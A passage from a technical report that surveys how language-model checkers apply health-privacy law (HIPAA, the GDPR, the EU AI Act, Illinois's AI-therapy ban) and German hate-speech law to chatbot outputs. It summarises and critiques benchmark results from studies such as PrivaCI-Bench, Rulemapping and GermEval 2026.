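| Hospital chatbot | Her employer | Deciding on a promotion | Signed | Permitted |
| Her sister | Her employer | Gossip | None | Not applicable |

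HIPAA doesn't bind the sister, though another law might. A filter that searches for names and diagnoses would treat all five messages alike. To tell them apart, a checker needs facts from the hospital's systems, such as who is logged in, whether that doctor treats Reyes and whether a signed form is on file. The doctor's purpose is the hardest to establish, because a doctor who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity may type the same request as one who is treating her.

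The GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles personal data, not just health care. Under Article 6, the organisation needs a lawful basis, such as consent, a contract or a legal obligation. Article 9 bans the use of health data and other sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as the one for medical care. Article 5 adds general principles, including that an organisation should use no more data than the purpose requires. A hospital in Lyon that sends a diagnosis to the treating doctor has to satisfy all three articles, and it could breach Article 5 by attaching the patient's entire file.

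### Removing the patient's identity

A hospital can avoid many of these questions by removing whatever links the information to a patient, because HIPAA's privacy rule doesn't protect information that no longer identifies anyone. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services, describes the two methods the law allows, one close to a pure rule and the other a standard.

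Under the rule, called Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, most places smaller than a state, and all parts of a date except the year. The list also covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members, and it applies to free text such as a chatbot's sentences. Software can do much of this work. For example, "Anna Reyes, 93, of Bend, Oregon, had a stroke on 4 March 2026" becomes "A woman aged 90 or over in Oregon had a stroke in 2026."

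Even Safe Harbor requires some judgement, because the hospital must not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone. The sentence "The state's only lighthouse keeper had a stroke in 2026" contains no name, town or exact date, but it describes only one person.

Under the Expert Determination standard, an expert decides whether the risk that a recipient could identify someone is "very small". According to the Network for Public Health Law (2020), the expert often considers how easily someone could link the data to a source that reveals identities, and may calculate the risk in several ways. The expert then confirms that the risk is acceptable for the anticipated recipients and documents the methods and results. A table of patients that passes for a research team bound by contract might fail for publication on a website. Expert Determination can also preserve exact dates,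 which Safe Harbor would delete but a study of seasonal illness needs.

A checker can't repeat an expert's analysis for each message. But an expert could approve a fixed procedure, such as releasing only counts of 20 or more patients, and a program could enforce it. The expert would have to consider what a series of answers could reveal together, because a user might ask for counts by age and then by town and combine them to identify patients.

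### PrivaCI-Bench: three laws and three kinds of evidence

PrivaCI-Bench, by Li and colleagues, tests whether models can judge the legality of disclosures and other uses of data or AI. The model reads a short description of an event and answers whether a named law permits it, prohibits it or doesn't apply. The 214 HIPAA examples come from court cases. The GDPR set has 2,462 violations from databases of real cases and 675 permitted examples, mostly from companies' privacy policies. GPT-4o wrote the 3,000 AI Act examples.

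Li and colleagues prompted the models in up to three ways: asking for a verdict directly, asking for a plan and step-by-step reasoning first, and supplying provisions that a search program had retrieved. The table gives each method's percentage accuracy in that order. The last row is the calculated score for always giving each law's most common answer.

| Model | HIPAA | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
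| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.3 / 81.8 / – | 90.7 / 47.9 / – | 72.9 / 60.7 / – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.8 / 67.8 / – | 92.0 / 65.7 / – | 73.8 / 66.6 / – |
| QwQ-32B | 70.1 / 88.3 / – | 80.5 / 90.1 / – | 78.2 / 75.3 / – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.6 / 85.5 / 88.3 | 85.3 / 90.3 / 76.6 | 61.3 / 59.4 / 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7 / 72.4 / 71.5 | 89.0 / 88.8 / 82.4 | 49.9 / 65.3 / 55.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.8 / 60.7 / 65.0 | 72.3 / 68.0 / 43.4 | 49.8 / 43.5 / 45.6 |
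| Same answer every time | 50.2 | 78.5 | 34.3 |

The GDPR scores are the highest, but answering "prohibited" every time would get 78.5 percent. A model could also often tell the permitted examples from the prohibited ones by style, without knowing any law, because most of the permitted examples come from companies' own privacy policies and the prohibited ones from accounts of wrongdoing. No court or regulator approved those policies. Li and colleagues reason that large companies write them carefully to satisfy privacy law, but one of the two collections dates from 2016, two years before the GDPR applied. Code-as-Auditor, which had to name the articles violated instead of giving one verdict, reached an F1 of only 0.612 on the GDPR.

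**The AI Act scores** are the lowest, but for some models they are also the furthest above the last row. Their labels come from the EU AI Act Compliance Checker, an online questionnaire that companies fill in to find out whether the Act permits their system. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, runs the website, although Li and colleagues call the questionnaire official. Small companies without lawyers increasingly use such tools, and *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines how much of the Act the tools cover.

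To create the examples, Li and colleagues listed possible sequences of answers and had GPT-4o write a story around each one. The stories left out some facts. For example, one sequence led to "prohibited" because the system sorted people by biometric data and gave them social scores, but the story describes emotion-reading software and never mentions social scoring. A model given only the story lacks part of the reason for the label.

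The prompting methods had no consistent effect. Step-by-step reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy on HIPAA by 18 points and lowered DeepSeek-R1's on the GDPR by 43 points. Part of that drop may come from the test setup, because Li and colleagues limited each answer to 512 tokens and counted unreadable answers as wrong, which penalises models that reason at length. Compared with direct prompting, retrieval improved the accuracy of all three models tested on HIPAA and reduced it for all three on the GDPR. Accuracy improved when the researchers supplied the correct features of the flow and the applicable provisions. Finding the right provisions therefore seems to be a weak point, although naming them can also hint at the verdict.

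Li and colleagues also included 69 American privacy cases under a mixture of laws. The best score was 72.5 percent, lower than the 84 percent a checker would have scored by always answering "prohibited".

### Training on verdicts

PrivaCI-Bench can also supply training data. In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) used four-fifths of the benchmark's cases to train OpenThinker-7B, a small open model, and kept the rest for testing. They first trained the model to imitate 5,080 pieces of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, after checking that each reached the correct verdict. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on the same cases, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

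| Stage | HIPAA | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.4% | 87.3% | 70.5% |
| After imitation | 86.0% | 91.7% | 84.3% |
| After rewards | 88.4% | 92.2% | 84.3% |

The percentages correspond to about 43 HIPAA cases, 628 GDPR cases and 600 AI Act cases. Training with rewards therefore added one correct verdict on HIPAA, three on the GDPR and none on the AI Act. Nearly all the improvement came from imitation, and most of it was on the invented AI Act stories, where the model could learn the patterns of one questionnaire and one writer. The reward depended only on the verdict, so a correct verdict received the same reward even if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

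A training set like this can cover only situations that someone has collected. In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) generated cases from the laws themselves. They divided the AI Act and the GDPR into trees of chapters, articles and clauses. For each clause, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one permitted and one prohibited case about a language model, with parties, facts and arguments for both sides. This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR. They then trained a model called Compliance Reasoner on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Because the two verdicts are equally common, guessing would score about 50 percent.

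| Model | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| Compliance Reasoner | 66.9% | 77.3% |
| Context Reasoner, 8B version | 57.2% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.0% | 64.0% |

The last row casts doubt on the test. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote each case to describe either permitted or prohibited conduct, but when it read the AI Act cases without the labels, it reached the intended verdict only 59 percent of the time. Either the cases often omit the decisive fact or many of the labels are wrong. Three doctoral students rated samples above 95 percent for fit with the law, coherence and relevance, but those ratings don't show whether a lawyer would reach the intended verdict.

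Some of the clauses are also poor starting points, because the method used every part of the AI Act, including the chapters on governance and the Commission's powers, which have little bearing on what a chatbot may do. Compliance Reasoner scored 54.4 percent, barely better than guessing, on the chapter on banned practices, which is far more relevant to outputs.

Neither paper directly compares generated cases with real ones. The closest evidence is Context Reasoner's results on both tests. The 7B version scored 84 percent on PrivaCI-Bench's AI Act cases and 92 percent on its GDPR cases. On the cases generated from the statutes, the 8B version did about as well as an untrained Qwen3-8B. Success on one set of privacy cases is therefore weak evidence of success on another. A company would need cases from its own service to know which set, if either, resembles them.

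### Facts the description leaves out

*ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a hybrid checker for incomplete descriptions. In its example, a statement that a user accepted ChatGPT's terms and conditions isn't enough to establish valid consent, because Article 8 of the GDPR requires a parent's consent instead if the user is a child under 13 in the European Union. For each GDPR provision, a model answers "yes", "no" or "not sure", and a program combines the answers.

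The program first checks whether the law applies, then special provisions such as those on children and health data, then ordinary provisions, and finally general principles. When two levels conflict, the earlier one prevails. Article 9, on health data, can therefore override Article 6, on lawful bases, although Li and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars think an organisation must satisfy both. This ordering conflicts with *ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst* (2023), in which the CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled that an organisation relying on Article 9's medical exception also needs a basis under Article 6.

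Li and colleagues tested ContextLens on part of PrivaCI-Bench. The table gives accuracy with a direct prompt and with ContextLens.

| Model | GDPR, direct | GDPR, ContextLens | AI Act, direct | AI Act, ContextLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% | 88.9% | 58.7% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.2% | 91.9% | 71.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 89.3% | 75.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5 | 87.6% | 81.9% | 74.8% | 86.3% |
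| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.0% | 83.1% | 80.0% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.4% | 80.9% | 84.0% | 86.3% |

The gains on the AI Act are large, but for that law ContextLens gives the model questions from the same online questionnaire that was used to produce the test cases. GPT-4o wrote each story from a set of answers to the questionnaire, so the model only had to recover those answers, and the program then followed the questionnaire to the label. ContextLens had no such advantage on the GDPR, where only one of the eight models tested, Llama, improved.

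Two of the GDPR errors show what can go wrong. In the first, Microsoft updated its privacy policy and told its users. Gemini found no consent or legal obligation and could not tell whether a contract made the processing necessary. With no lawful basis confirmed, the program defaulted to "prohibited", but the label was "permitted". Code-as-Auditor has the opposite default and counts missing facts in favour of the accused. Li and colleagues chose "prohibited" because they consider a missed violation worse than a false alarm, and they recommend that a person review cases decided this way. They also suspect that the label in the Microsoft case is wrong. Their default explains only part of Gemini's decline, since leaving out the cases it decided raises accuracy by just 2 percentage points, from 83.1 to 85.1 percent.

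The second error involved a doctor's website that had no privacy policy. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the doctor's failure to inform patients. But the question covered only whether a lawful basis existed, so the model answered "yes" for contract as a lawful basis, and the program's final verdict was "permitted". Dividing a law into narrow questions can therefore discard a violation that the model has already identified.

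ContextLens also lists the missing facts, which could be more useful than its verdicts. GPT-4o-mini found at least one missing fact in 99 percent of the GDPR cases and about five per case on average. This is unsurprising because the descriptions in PrivaCI-Bench's GDPR set average fewer than 60 words. Two graduate students with legal training checked 30 cases for each of three models and agreed perfectly with every model on the GDPR (a kappa of 1), but the models agreed much less with one another (a kappa of 0.21). The students were asked whether the listed gaps were plausible, which is much easier to agree on than finding the same gaps independently.

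A list of five missing facts for almost every message would overwhelm a reviewer. A company would do better to decide in advance which facts can change the result, such as the user's age, and give the checker access to company records of those facts.

### Who may see the record

A model can classify most HIPAA cases correctly and still miss most violations. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on PrivaCI-Bench's 214 HIPAA examples. The most accurate, GPT-5.4-mini, correctly classified 87.8 percent of them as permitted, prohibited or not applicable. But only 20 of the disclosures were prohibited, and it labelled 11 of those as permitted, so its recall for violations was at most 45 percent. A checker that never labelled a disclosure as prohibited but made no other mistakes would have scored 90.7 percent overall.

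Twenty violations are too few to estimate the model's recall precisely. If it caught the other nine, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 23 to 68 percent. Even 68 percent recall would protect a hospital's patients poorly. The model's overall score is also no better than the 89.3 percent that DeepSeek-R1, a much older model, achieved on the same set with a different prompt.

Thornton and colleagues propose that a separate program, rather than the chatbot, decide which hospital documents a requester may see. The program checks the requester's role, whether the requester is responsible for the patient, and a label on each document that lists the roles allowed to see it. The chatbot receives only the permitted documents, so it can't reveal the others however the requester phrases a question.

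They tested the idea on an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, which makes 2,520 possible requests. With labels written by hand, the program followed the clinic's policy on every request, as expected, because it was running that policy. The researchers then had the models write the labels, and the table compares the results with the handwritten policy. The last column counts the requests whose outcome changed when a model labelled the same documents five times.

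| Model | Sensitivity correct | Allowed roles correct | Wrongly released | Wrongly withheld | Changed over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

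The models were fairly good at recognising how sensitive a document was, because the evidence is in the document. They were much worse at listing who may see it. HIPAA limits who may receive a patient's record, but neither the law nor the record specifies which nurse in a clinic should have access, so the clinic has to decide. Combining five sets of labels by majority vote didn't determine who should have access. For Sonnet 5, the vote led to 66 wrongful releases, more than any of the five sets alone.

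A single person wrote the clinic's policy, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable alternatives. The changes between runs don't depend on that policy, but they aren't a fair way to rank the two companies' models, because the OpenAI models ran with randomness turned down where possible and the Claude models ran at their default settings. The program controls which documents the chatbot receives, not what it writes, so it wouldn't stop the chatbot from repeating information it received earlier in a conversation.

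### The same GDPR document, twenty times

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to write an impact assessment before it processes data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary, and set out the risks and the safeguards, but the law does not prescribe a format. In *From Regulation to Implementation*, Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026) had five models write the assessment for an invented case, running each of four prompts 20 times. They scored how consistently the same fields appeared across the 20 runs, where 1 means every field appeared every time.

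| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the sections | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Text of Article 35 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Plain summary of Article 35 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| List of 21 required items | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Supplying the text of the law made little difference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with it than when it chose its own sections. A list of 21 items, prepared by people who had already worked out what the article requires, helped the three least consistent models most. When the same models completed an industrial battery passport, which has a detailed template, nearly all the scores were 1.

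Qwen2.5-7B had the most consistent structure, but Sonnet 4.6 and Ministral included more of the required information. The scores may understate agreement if a model sometimes put the same content under different headings. The researchers also used a setting that adds some randomness.

These figures describe documents rather than verdicts on outputs, so they don't show how often a checker would reach a different verdict on the same output. They do suggest that a company shouldn't expect a model to check for the same things each time it is given the text of a broadly worded article. A fixed list of questions is safer, provided someone checks the list against the law.

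### Therapy by chatbot in Illinois

Health law also regulates who may give care. California's AB 489 prohibits an AI product from claiming a licence it doesn't hold. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* went further by restricting the service itself. It is meant to ensure that qualified, licensed or certified professionals deliver therapy, and to protect the public from unqualified providers, including "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". The governor signed it on 4 August 2025 and it took effect immediately, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025).

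For a company that offers a chatbot to the public, the main ban comes out roughly like this:

> Breach if: provides, advertises or offers therapy AND to the public in Illinois AND NOT conducted by a licensed professional AND NOT exempt

The exemptions cover religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. A separate provision allows licensed therapists to use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling, and supplementary work, such as maintaining records. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions alone, communicate therapeutically with clients, or produce treatment plans without professional review.

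A therapist's practice that uses a chatbot might therefore need a checker to sort messages like these:

| Message | Recipient | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Your session is on Tuesday at 3." | Client | Allow |
| "You have depression. Start these exercises tonight." | Client | Block |
| The same diagnosis and exercises, as a draft | Therapist, for review | Allow |
| "Many people sleep better after writing down their worries." | Client | Uncertain |

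A search for clinical words would catch the second message but also the third, which differs only in its recipient and in what happens next. The checker therefore needs information on whether the user is in Illinois, whether the reader is a client or a professional, and whether a professional has approved the plan. The last message could come from a self-help leaflet or be part of a treatment. The checker would need the whole conversation to distinguish these cases, because a chatbot can assess and treat someone over twenty messages, none of which looks like therapy on its own.

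For a public chatbot, the first question is whether the company is offering therapy. If it advertises an "AI therapist" in Illinois, the advertisement itself may break the law, and no output check can fix that. A general chatbot that comforts a grieving user is a harder case, because comfort is part of both therapy and ordinary conversation. Blocking every reply to a distressed user would also block a message telling someone in danger how to reach a crisis line. A better design would replace a blocked reply with a referral to human help.

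Testing such a checker would require licensed therapists to label whole conversations, including pairs with identical wording that differ in who receives it or whether the professional approved it. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposes a limited research exemption. If it passes, the checker would also need data on whether a user is taking part in an approved study.

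## Checking outputs against speech law and platform rules

Most offensive speech is legal, though it may break a platform's rules. For *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023), law students compared 488 posts from collections of toxic and hateful comments with 11 definitions of hate speech. The definitions came from Canada's criminal code, Canadian human rights codes and the policies of five social media platforms. The students found that only 22 posts, or 4.5 percent, met any of the definitions, and that another 28 were unclear. One commenter asked why anyone would lend money to a person who can be deported. Luo and colleagues call this discrimination but not hate speech, because it doesn't directly insult or dehumanise anyone.

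The gap is at least as wide in European law. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to criminalise incitement to hatred or violence against groups defined by race, religion or origin. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022) applied this standard to 425 German tweets that earlier researchers had labelled abusive or insulting, and fewer than 1 percent were punishable. If a company enforced this law with an offensive-language detector, nearly everything the detector flagged would be lawful.

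### What the Digital Services Act requires of platforms

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets out what platforms must do about illegal posts. The European Parliament summarises its principle as "what is illegal offline should also be illegal online". The Act doesn't define hate speech. It counts content as illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state, so a platform still needs to know each country's criminal code. These are the duties that most affect the design of a checker:

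| Article | Duty | What it means for a checker |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None to monitor all content | The platform may check only the posts that people report |
| 15 | Publish indicators of the accuracy of automated moderation | The platform has to measure the checker's errors |
| 16 | Decide on reports of illegal content promptly and objectively | The checker may help, but the platform must disclose the automation |
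| 17 | Give the user reasons for a removal | The checker has to record which law or platform rule the post broke |
| 18 | Tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | The checker has to distinguish urgent cases from other violations |
| 20 | Handle complaints under the supervision of qualified staff | Software alone can't decide a complaint |

Small companies are exempt from some of these duties. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body under Article 21.

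A platform that knows about illegal content and doesn't act promptly can lose its protection from liability. A user's report establishes that knowledge only if a careful company could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". The liability protection covers information that users supply, so a company may not be able to rely on it for what its own chatbot writes. Nearly all tests of speech-law checkers use posts by people, and a chatbot's answers may be easier or harder to judge.

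### Section 130 as a tree

Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code punishes incitement to hatred with between three months and five years in prison. Its first variant comes out roughly like this:

> Breach if: (incites hatred OR calls for violent or arbitrary measures) AND (against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group OR a section of the population OR an individual for belonging to one) AND in a manner suited to disturbing the public peace

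Von Cossel tested a hybrid checker called Rulemapping on this provision. A lawyer draws the provision as a tree, without writing code. Each branch ends in a yes-or-no question about one element of the provision, which a language model answers using a short explanation of that element.

Von Cossel works through a post saying, in dehumanising language, that ethnic Germans should be wiped out and replaced.

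| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does it incite hatred or call for violent measures? | Yes | It calls for the group's destruction |
| Does it attack a protected target? | Yes | Germans are a national group, and also a section of the population, since about 10 percent of residents are not German |
| Is it suited to disturbing the public peace? | No | Germans are the majority and face no realistic threat of exclusion |

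A post breaches this provision only if all three answers are "yes", so this one doesn't. It would probably still break a platform's ban on attacking people for their nationality.

Von Cossel calls this a contested case. The "no" is based on a legal commentary, so a model that had read only the statute could easily answer "yes" and reverse the verdict. A reviewer can see from the tree which answer decided the case, but not whether that answer was right.

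### The Rulemapping experiment

A legal researcher who didn't specialise in section 130 built the tree in about three hours, taking the explanations from commentaries and court decisions. Refining it on about 50 other posts took another four to five hours. Von Cossel then compared it with two policy prompts. The long prompt contained the statute, definitions of the elements, an account of how they combine, and an instruction to work through the elements in order. The short prompt only named the provision and asked whether the post was punishable.

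The main test used 868 posts on which two lay annotators had agreed. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Model | Tree | Long prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
| o1 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.95 |
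| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.97 |

With the prompts, every model flagged more lawful posts than illegal ones. With the tree, the first three models at least roughly doubled their precision and still caught more than 80 percent of the illegal posts. But the results depended heavily on the model. Of the other three, DeepSeek V3 still flagged too many posts, gpt-oss-120B missed half of the illegal ones, and GPT-5 mini missed 86 percent of them.

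On the 102 posts labelled by a lawyer, GPT-4o with the tree had the best precision, 0.62. It flagged 13 posts, 8 of them correctly. With the long prompt, it flagged 22 lawful posts, compared with 5 with the tree. GPT-5 mini with the tree flagged only one post, which was lawful. The set has only nine violations, too few to rank the models, but the results support the finding that the tree causes fewer false alarms than the prompts.

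The reference labels don't match section 130 exactly. They come from Zufall and colleagues' data set, whose annotation scheme follows the EU decision and leaves out the public peace condition because EU law makes it optional. Under that scheme the post about ethnic Germans would probably count as punishable, so a checker that applied section 130 perfectly would be marked wrong on some posts. The lawyer used the same scheme. The published scores also imply that about 80 of the 868 posts counted as illegal, whereas Zufall and colleagues counted only 40 in the full collection of 1,000 after a legal expert settled the disagreements. The two studies seem to have derived their final verdicts from the annotations differently.

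Von Cossel also works for the Rulemapping Group, and the experiment used a proprietary commercial version of the method. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might follow the long prompt more closely.

### Scope drift

Von Cossel attributes the prompted models' false alarms to scope drift, where a model told to apply one provision condemns whatever is morally offensive. The clearest examples were posts about Holocaust denial. Germany bans denial in section 130(3), but the task concerned only section 130(1). Most of the prompted models flagged these posts anyway, sometimes when a post merely mentioned denial.

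These are two different mistakes. If a post denies the Holocaust, the platform may have to remove it, and the model has only named the wrong paragraph of the law. That still matters because the platform has to tell the user which law the post broke. If a post only mentions denial, for example in a history lesson, the platform would remove lawful speech if it acted on the flag. The benchmark counts both as false alarms, so its precision figures somewhat understate how well the prompts would work for a platform that enforces the whole criminal code.

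Von Cossel suggests that models learn this habit from their training data, where labels for offensiveness are far more common than labels for illegality (about nine to one in one German data set). This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Simple arithmetic may explain part of the tree's advantage. Suppose a model wrongly answers "yes" to 10 percent of the questions whose answer should be "no". It would flag 10 percent of the posts that lack one required element but, if its mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent of those that lack two.

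### How one wrong answer defeats the tree

The same arithmetic causes a model to miss illegal posts. If it recognises each of three required elements 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it recognises all three in only 73 percent of illegal posts. One wrong "no" clears a post, even if the other elements are obvious. A model that judges the whole post at once can let strong evidence on some elements outweigh doubt about another, although the law doesn't allow a court to do that.

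GPT-5 mini is the extreme case. It could recognise illegal posts, since it caught 97 percent of them with the short prompt, but it caught only 14 percent with the tree. For nearly all the posts it missed, it must have answered "no" to at least one required question. The summary scores don't show which question, though the one about the public peace is a likely candidate because it is so open-ended. The tree was built and first tested with GPT-4o, so its questions may also suit that model better. A company that changes the model behind a tree should therefore retest every question, not only the final verdict.

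Von Cossel proposes replacing the yes-or-no answers with probabilities, as PL-Guard does for general safety rules. This would prevent a slight doubt from having the same effect as a firm "no". The company would then have to choose a threshold, which is harder to justify to a user than a list of elements.

### Which elements people agree on

A model can't reliably match human judgement on a question that people answer differently. In Zufall and colleagues' data set, the two lay annotators and the lawyer agreed fairly well on whether a post incites violence, with pairwise kappas between 0.56 and 0.74. On whether a post incites hatred, the kappas were between 0.00 and 0.39. These figures are unstable because few posts incited hatred, but the lower agreement fits the wording, since a call to burn a building is usually recognisable, while contempt and incitement to hatred differ by degree.

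The same difference appeared in a 2022 experiment by Zufall and colleagues, who trained a small German language model called GBERT as a classifier. Its F1 was 0.72 for inciting violence and 0.11 for inciting hatred. When it judged directly whether a post was punishable, its F1 was 0.39, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.28. The researchers then trained separate models to identify the target and the conduct, and combined their answers with a decision tree. Splitting up the law this way raised F1 only to 0.42, though some of the separate models were weak. Rulemapping applied much the same idea to more capable models.

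In a preliminary study, Zufall and colleagues asked public prosecutors from a German cybercrime centre to judge 156 invented posts under section 130 of the Criminal Code. The prosecutors agreed closely with one another, but laypeople who had only the text of the law agreed very little. A decision tree made laypeople's judgments more consistent and brought them closer to the prosecutors' judgments.

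Other experts have agreed much less. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), three experts judged whether 100 hateful English posts about immigrants and women could be prosecuted in three countries.

| Law | Average kappa | All three said yes | Experts split | All three said no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.19 | 4 | 48 | 48 |
| Italy | 0.42 | 9 | 33 | 58 |
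| United Kingdom | 0.43 | 8 | 33 | 59 |

Under Greek law, the experts disagreed on almost half of the posts. The main difficulty was deciding, without context, whether a post could incite violence. One post read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two experts thought it did not necessarily have a racial motive. The third judged it open to prosecution, given its timing and the dispute over the US-Mexico border.

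These experts were a doctoral candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a graduate in European law, and all worked from English translations of the statutes. Practising prosecutors from each country would probably agree more often, as the German ones did. But the German prosecutors judged posts that volunteers had written to look like incitement, and these may have been clearer than real posts. A company that hires lawyers to label posts should tell them, and the checker, whether to consider political context.

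### Does more legal text help?

The evidence is mixed on whether adding more of the law to a policy prompt improves it. Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025), in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, gave models different amounts of information about section 130, from its title alone, through its full or simplified text, to a breakdown of the offence into parts. The models did better with more abstract information than with more detailed information, but even then they barely matched laypeople who used the annotation scheme and remained well behind legal experts. Von Cossel's long prompt also brought no consistent gain, since it raised Mistral Large's precision but lowered its recall, and made GPT-4o slightly less precise.

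A later study of different offences found the opposite. GermEval 2026, a competition for German language software, included a task on insult and defamation under sections 185 to 187 of the criminal code. These sections protect a person's honour. Section 185 covers insults, 186 covers damaging claims that nobody can prove true, and 187 covers claims that the speaker knows to be false. Paul (2026), in *KONVENS 2026*, lists this task with three others, which were detecting calls to action, attacks on the democratic order and positive statements about violence.

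Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, describe the six questions behind the labels:

1. Does the post target a living person or a specific group?
2. Is it disparaging?
3. Is it an opinion or a factual claim?
4. If it is an opinion, is it a taboo-breaking insult meant only to demean?
5. Does it contribute to a debate of public interest?
6. Does it go beyond plausible criticism, mainly to offend?

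The scheme stops at the third question if a post makes a damaging factual claim, because whether the claim is punishable can depend on whether it is true, and the post can't show that. Gnadt and colleagues treated such cases as not punishable when they combined the six answers. A chatbot that invents a bribery conviction for a real mayor has made a factual claim, not an insult, so a good score on this task is weak evidence that a checker would catch it. Catching it would require a reliable source on the mayor.

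Gnadt and colleagues gave four open models different amounts of legal detail. Across the models, macro-F1 (averaged over punishable and lawful posts) rose from 0.534 with only the section titles to 0.592 when the model answered the six questions separately. Adding labelled examples to the prompt raised macro-F1 from 0.495 to 0.574. Examples chosen for their similarity to the post helped about as much as examples picked at random.

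The table compares several systems on labelled tweets that were held back from each system's examples or training. The first row gives the calculated score for a system that never flags anything.

| System | Macro-F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0.47 | – | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, section titles only | 0.44 | – | – |
| Copy the label of the most similar tweet | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
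| GPT-5.5, six questions and examples | 0.72 | – | – |
| Gemma-4 26B, six questions and examples | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-4 E4B, fine-tuned | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Nine fine-tuned models voting | 0.82 | – | – |

Given the section titles, GPT-5.5 scored lower than a checker that never flags anything. The six questions and the examples together brought it close to the best prompted system, though the test can't separate their effects. Even at their best settings, the four open models missed between 26 and 57 percent of the punishable posts, and Gnadt and colleagues recommend the models only for sorting posts for human review. They ran the models with extended reasoning turned off, which may have reduced accuracy somewhat on a task with six linked questions.

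Ludwig and colleagues studied a different offence with different models, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Together with von Cossel's result, they suggest that splitting the law into separate questions and showing the model decided examples is more promising than adding explanation to a single prompt. A company would have to check whether this holds for its own model and the legal provision it applies.

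### What the winning system gained from training

The voting system in the last row won all four tasks. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, combined the votes of nine fine-tuned models for each task, expecting that different models would rarely fail on the same tweet. For defamation, the nine were versions of two fairly small models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Together they scored a macro-F1 of 0.83 on the competition's own test of 577 tweets, compared with 0.74 for Gnadt and colleagues' best entry.

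Training helped more than prompting for every model that Steigerwald and colleagues tried. The largest, with 128 billion parameters, gained 13 points on defamation and 36 on attacks against the democratic order. The second task is hard because it requires distinguishing sharp criticism of the government from illegal agitation, and the top score was only 0.72. The top score on violence was 0.55.

This is good evidence that labelled examples can teach a model a legal boundary that a prompt doesn't convey, but much weaker evidence about chatbots. All the tweets come from one network of right-wing extremists, and a program that copied the label of the most similar tweet did better than several language models, so much of the task may be recognising familiar phrases. Steigerwald and colleagues say the system needs new validation before anyone uses it on another platform, in another language or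 under another country's law. They don't report separate precision and recall for defamation, so the score doesn't show how many offences the winning system missed.

### Rules a platform can rewrite

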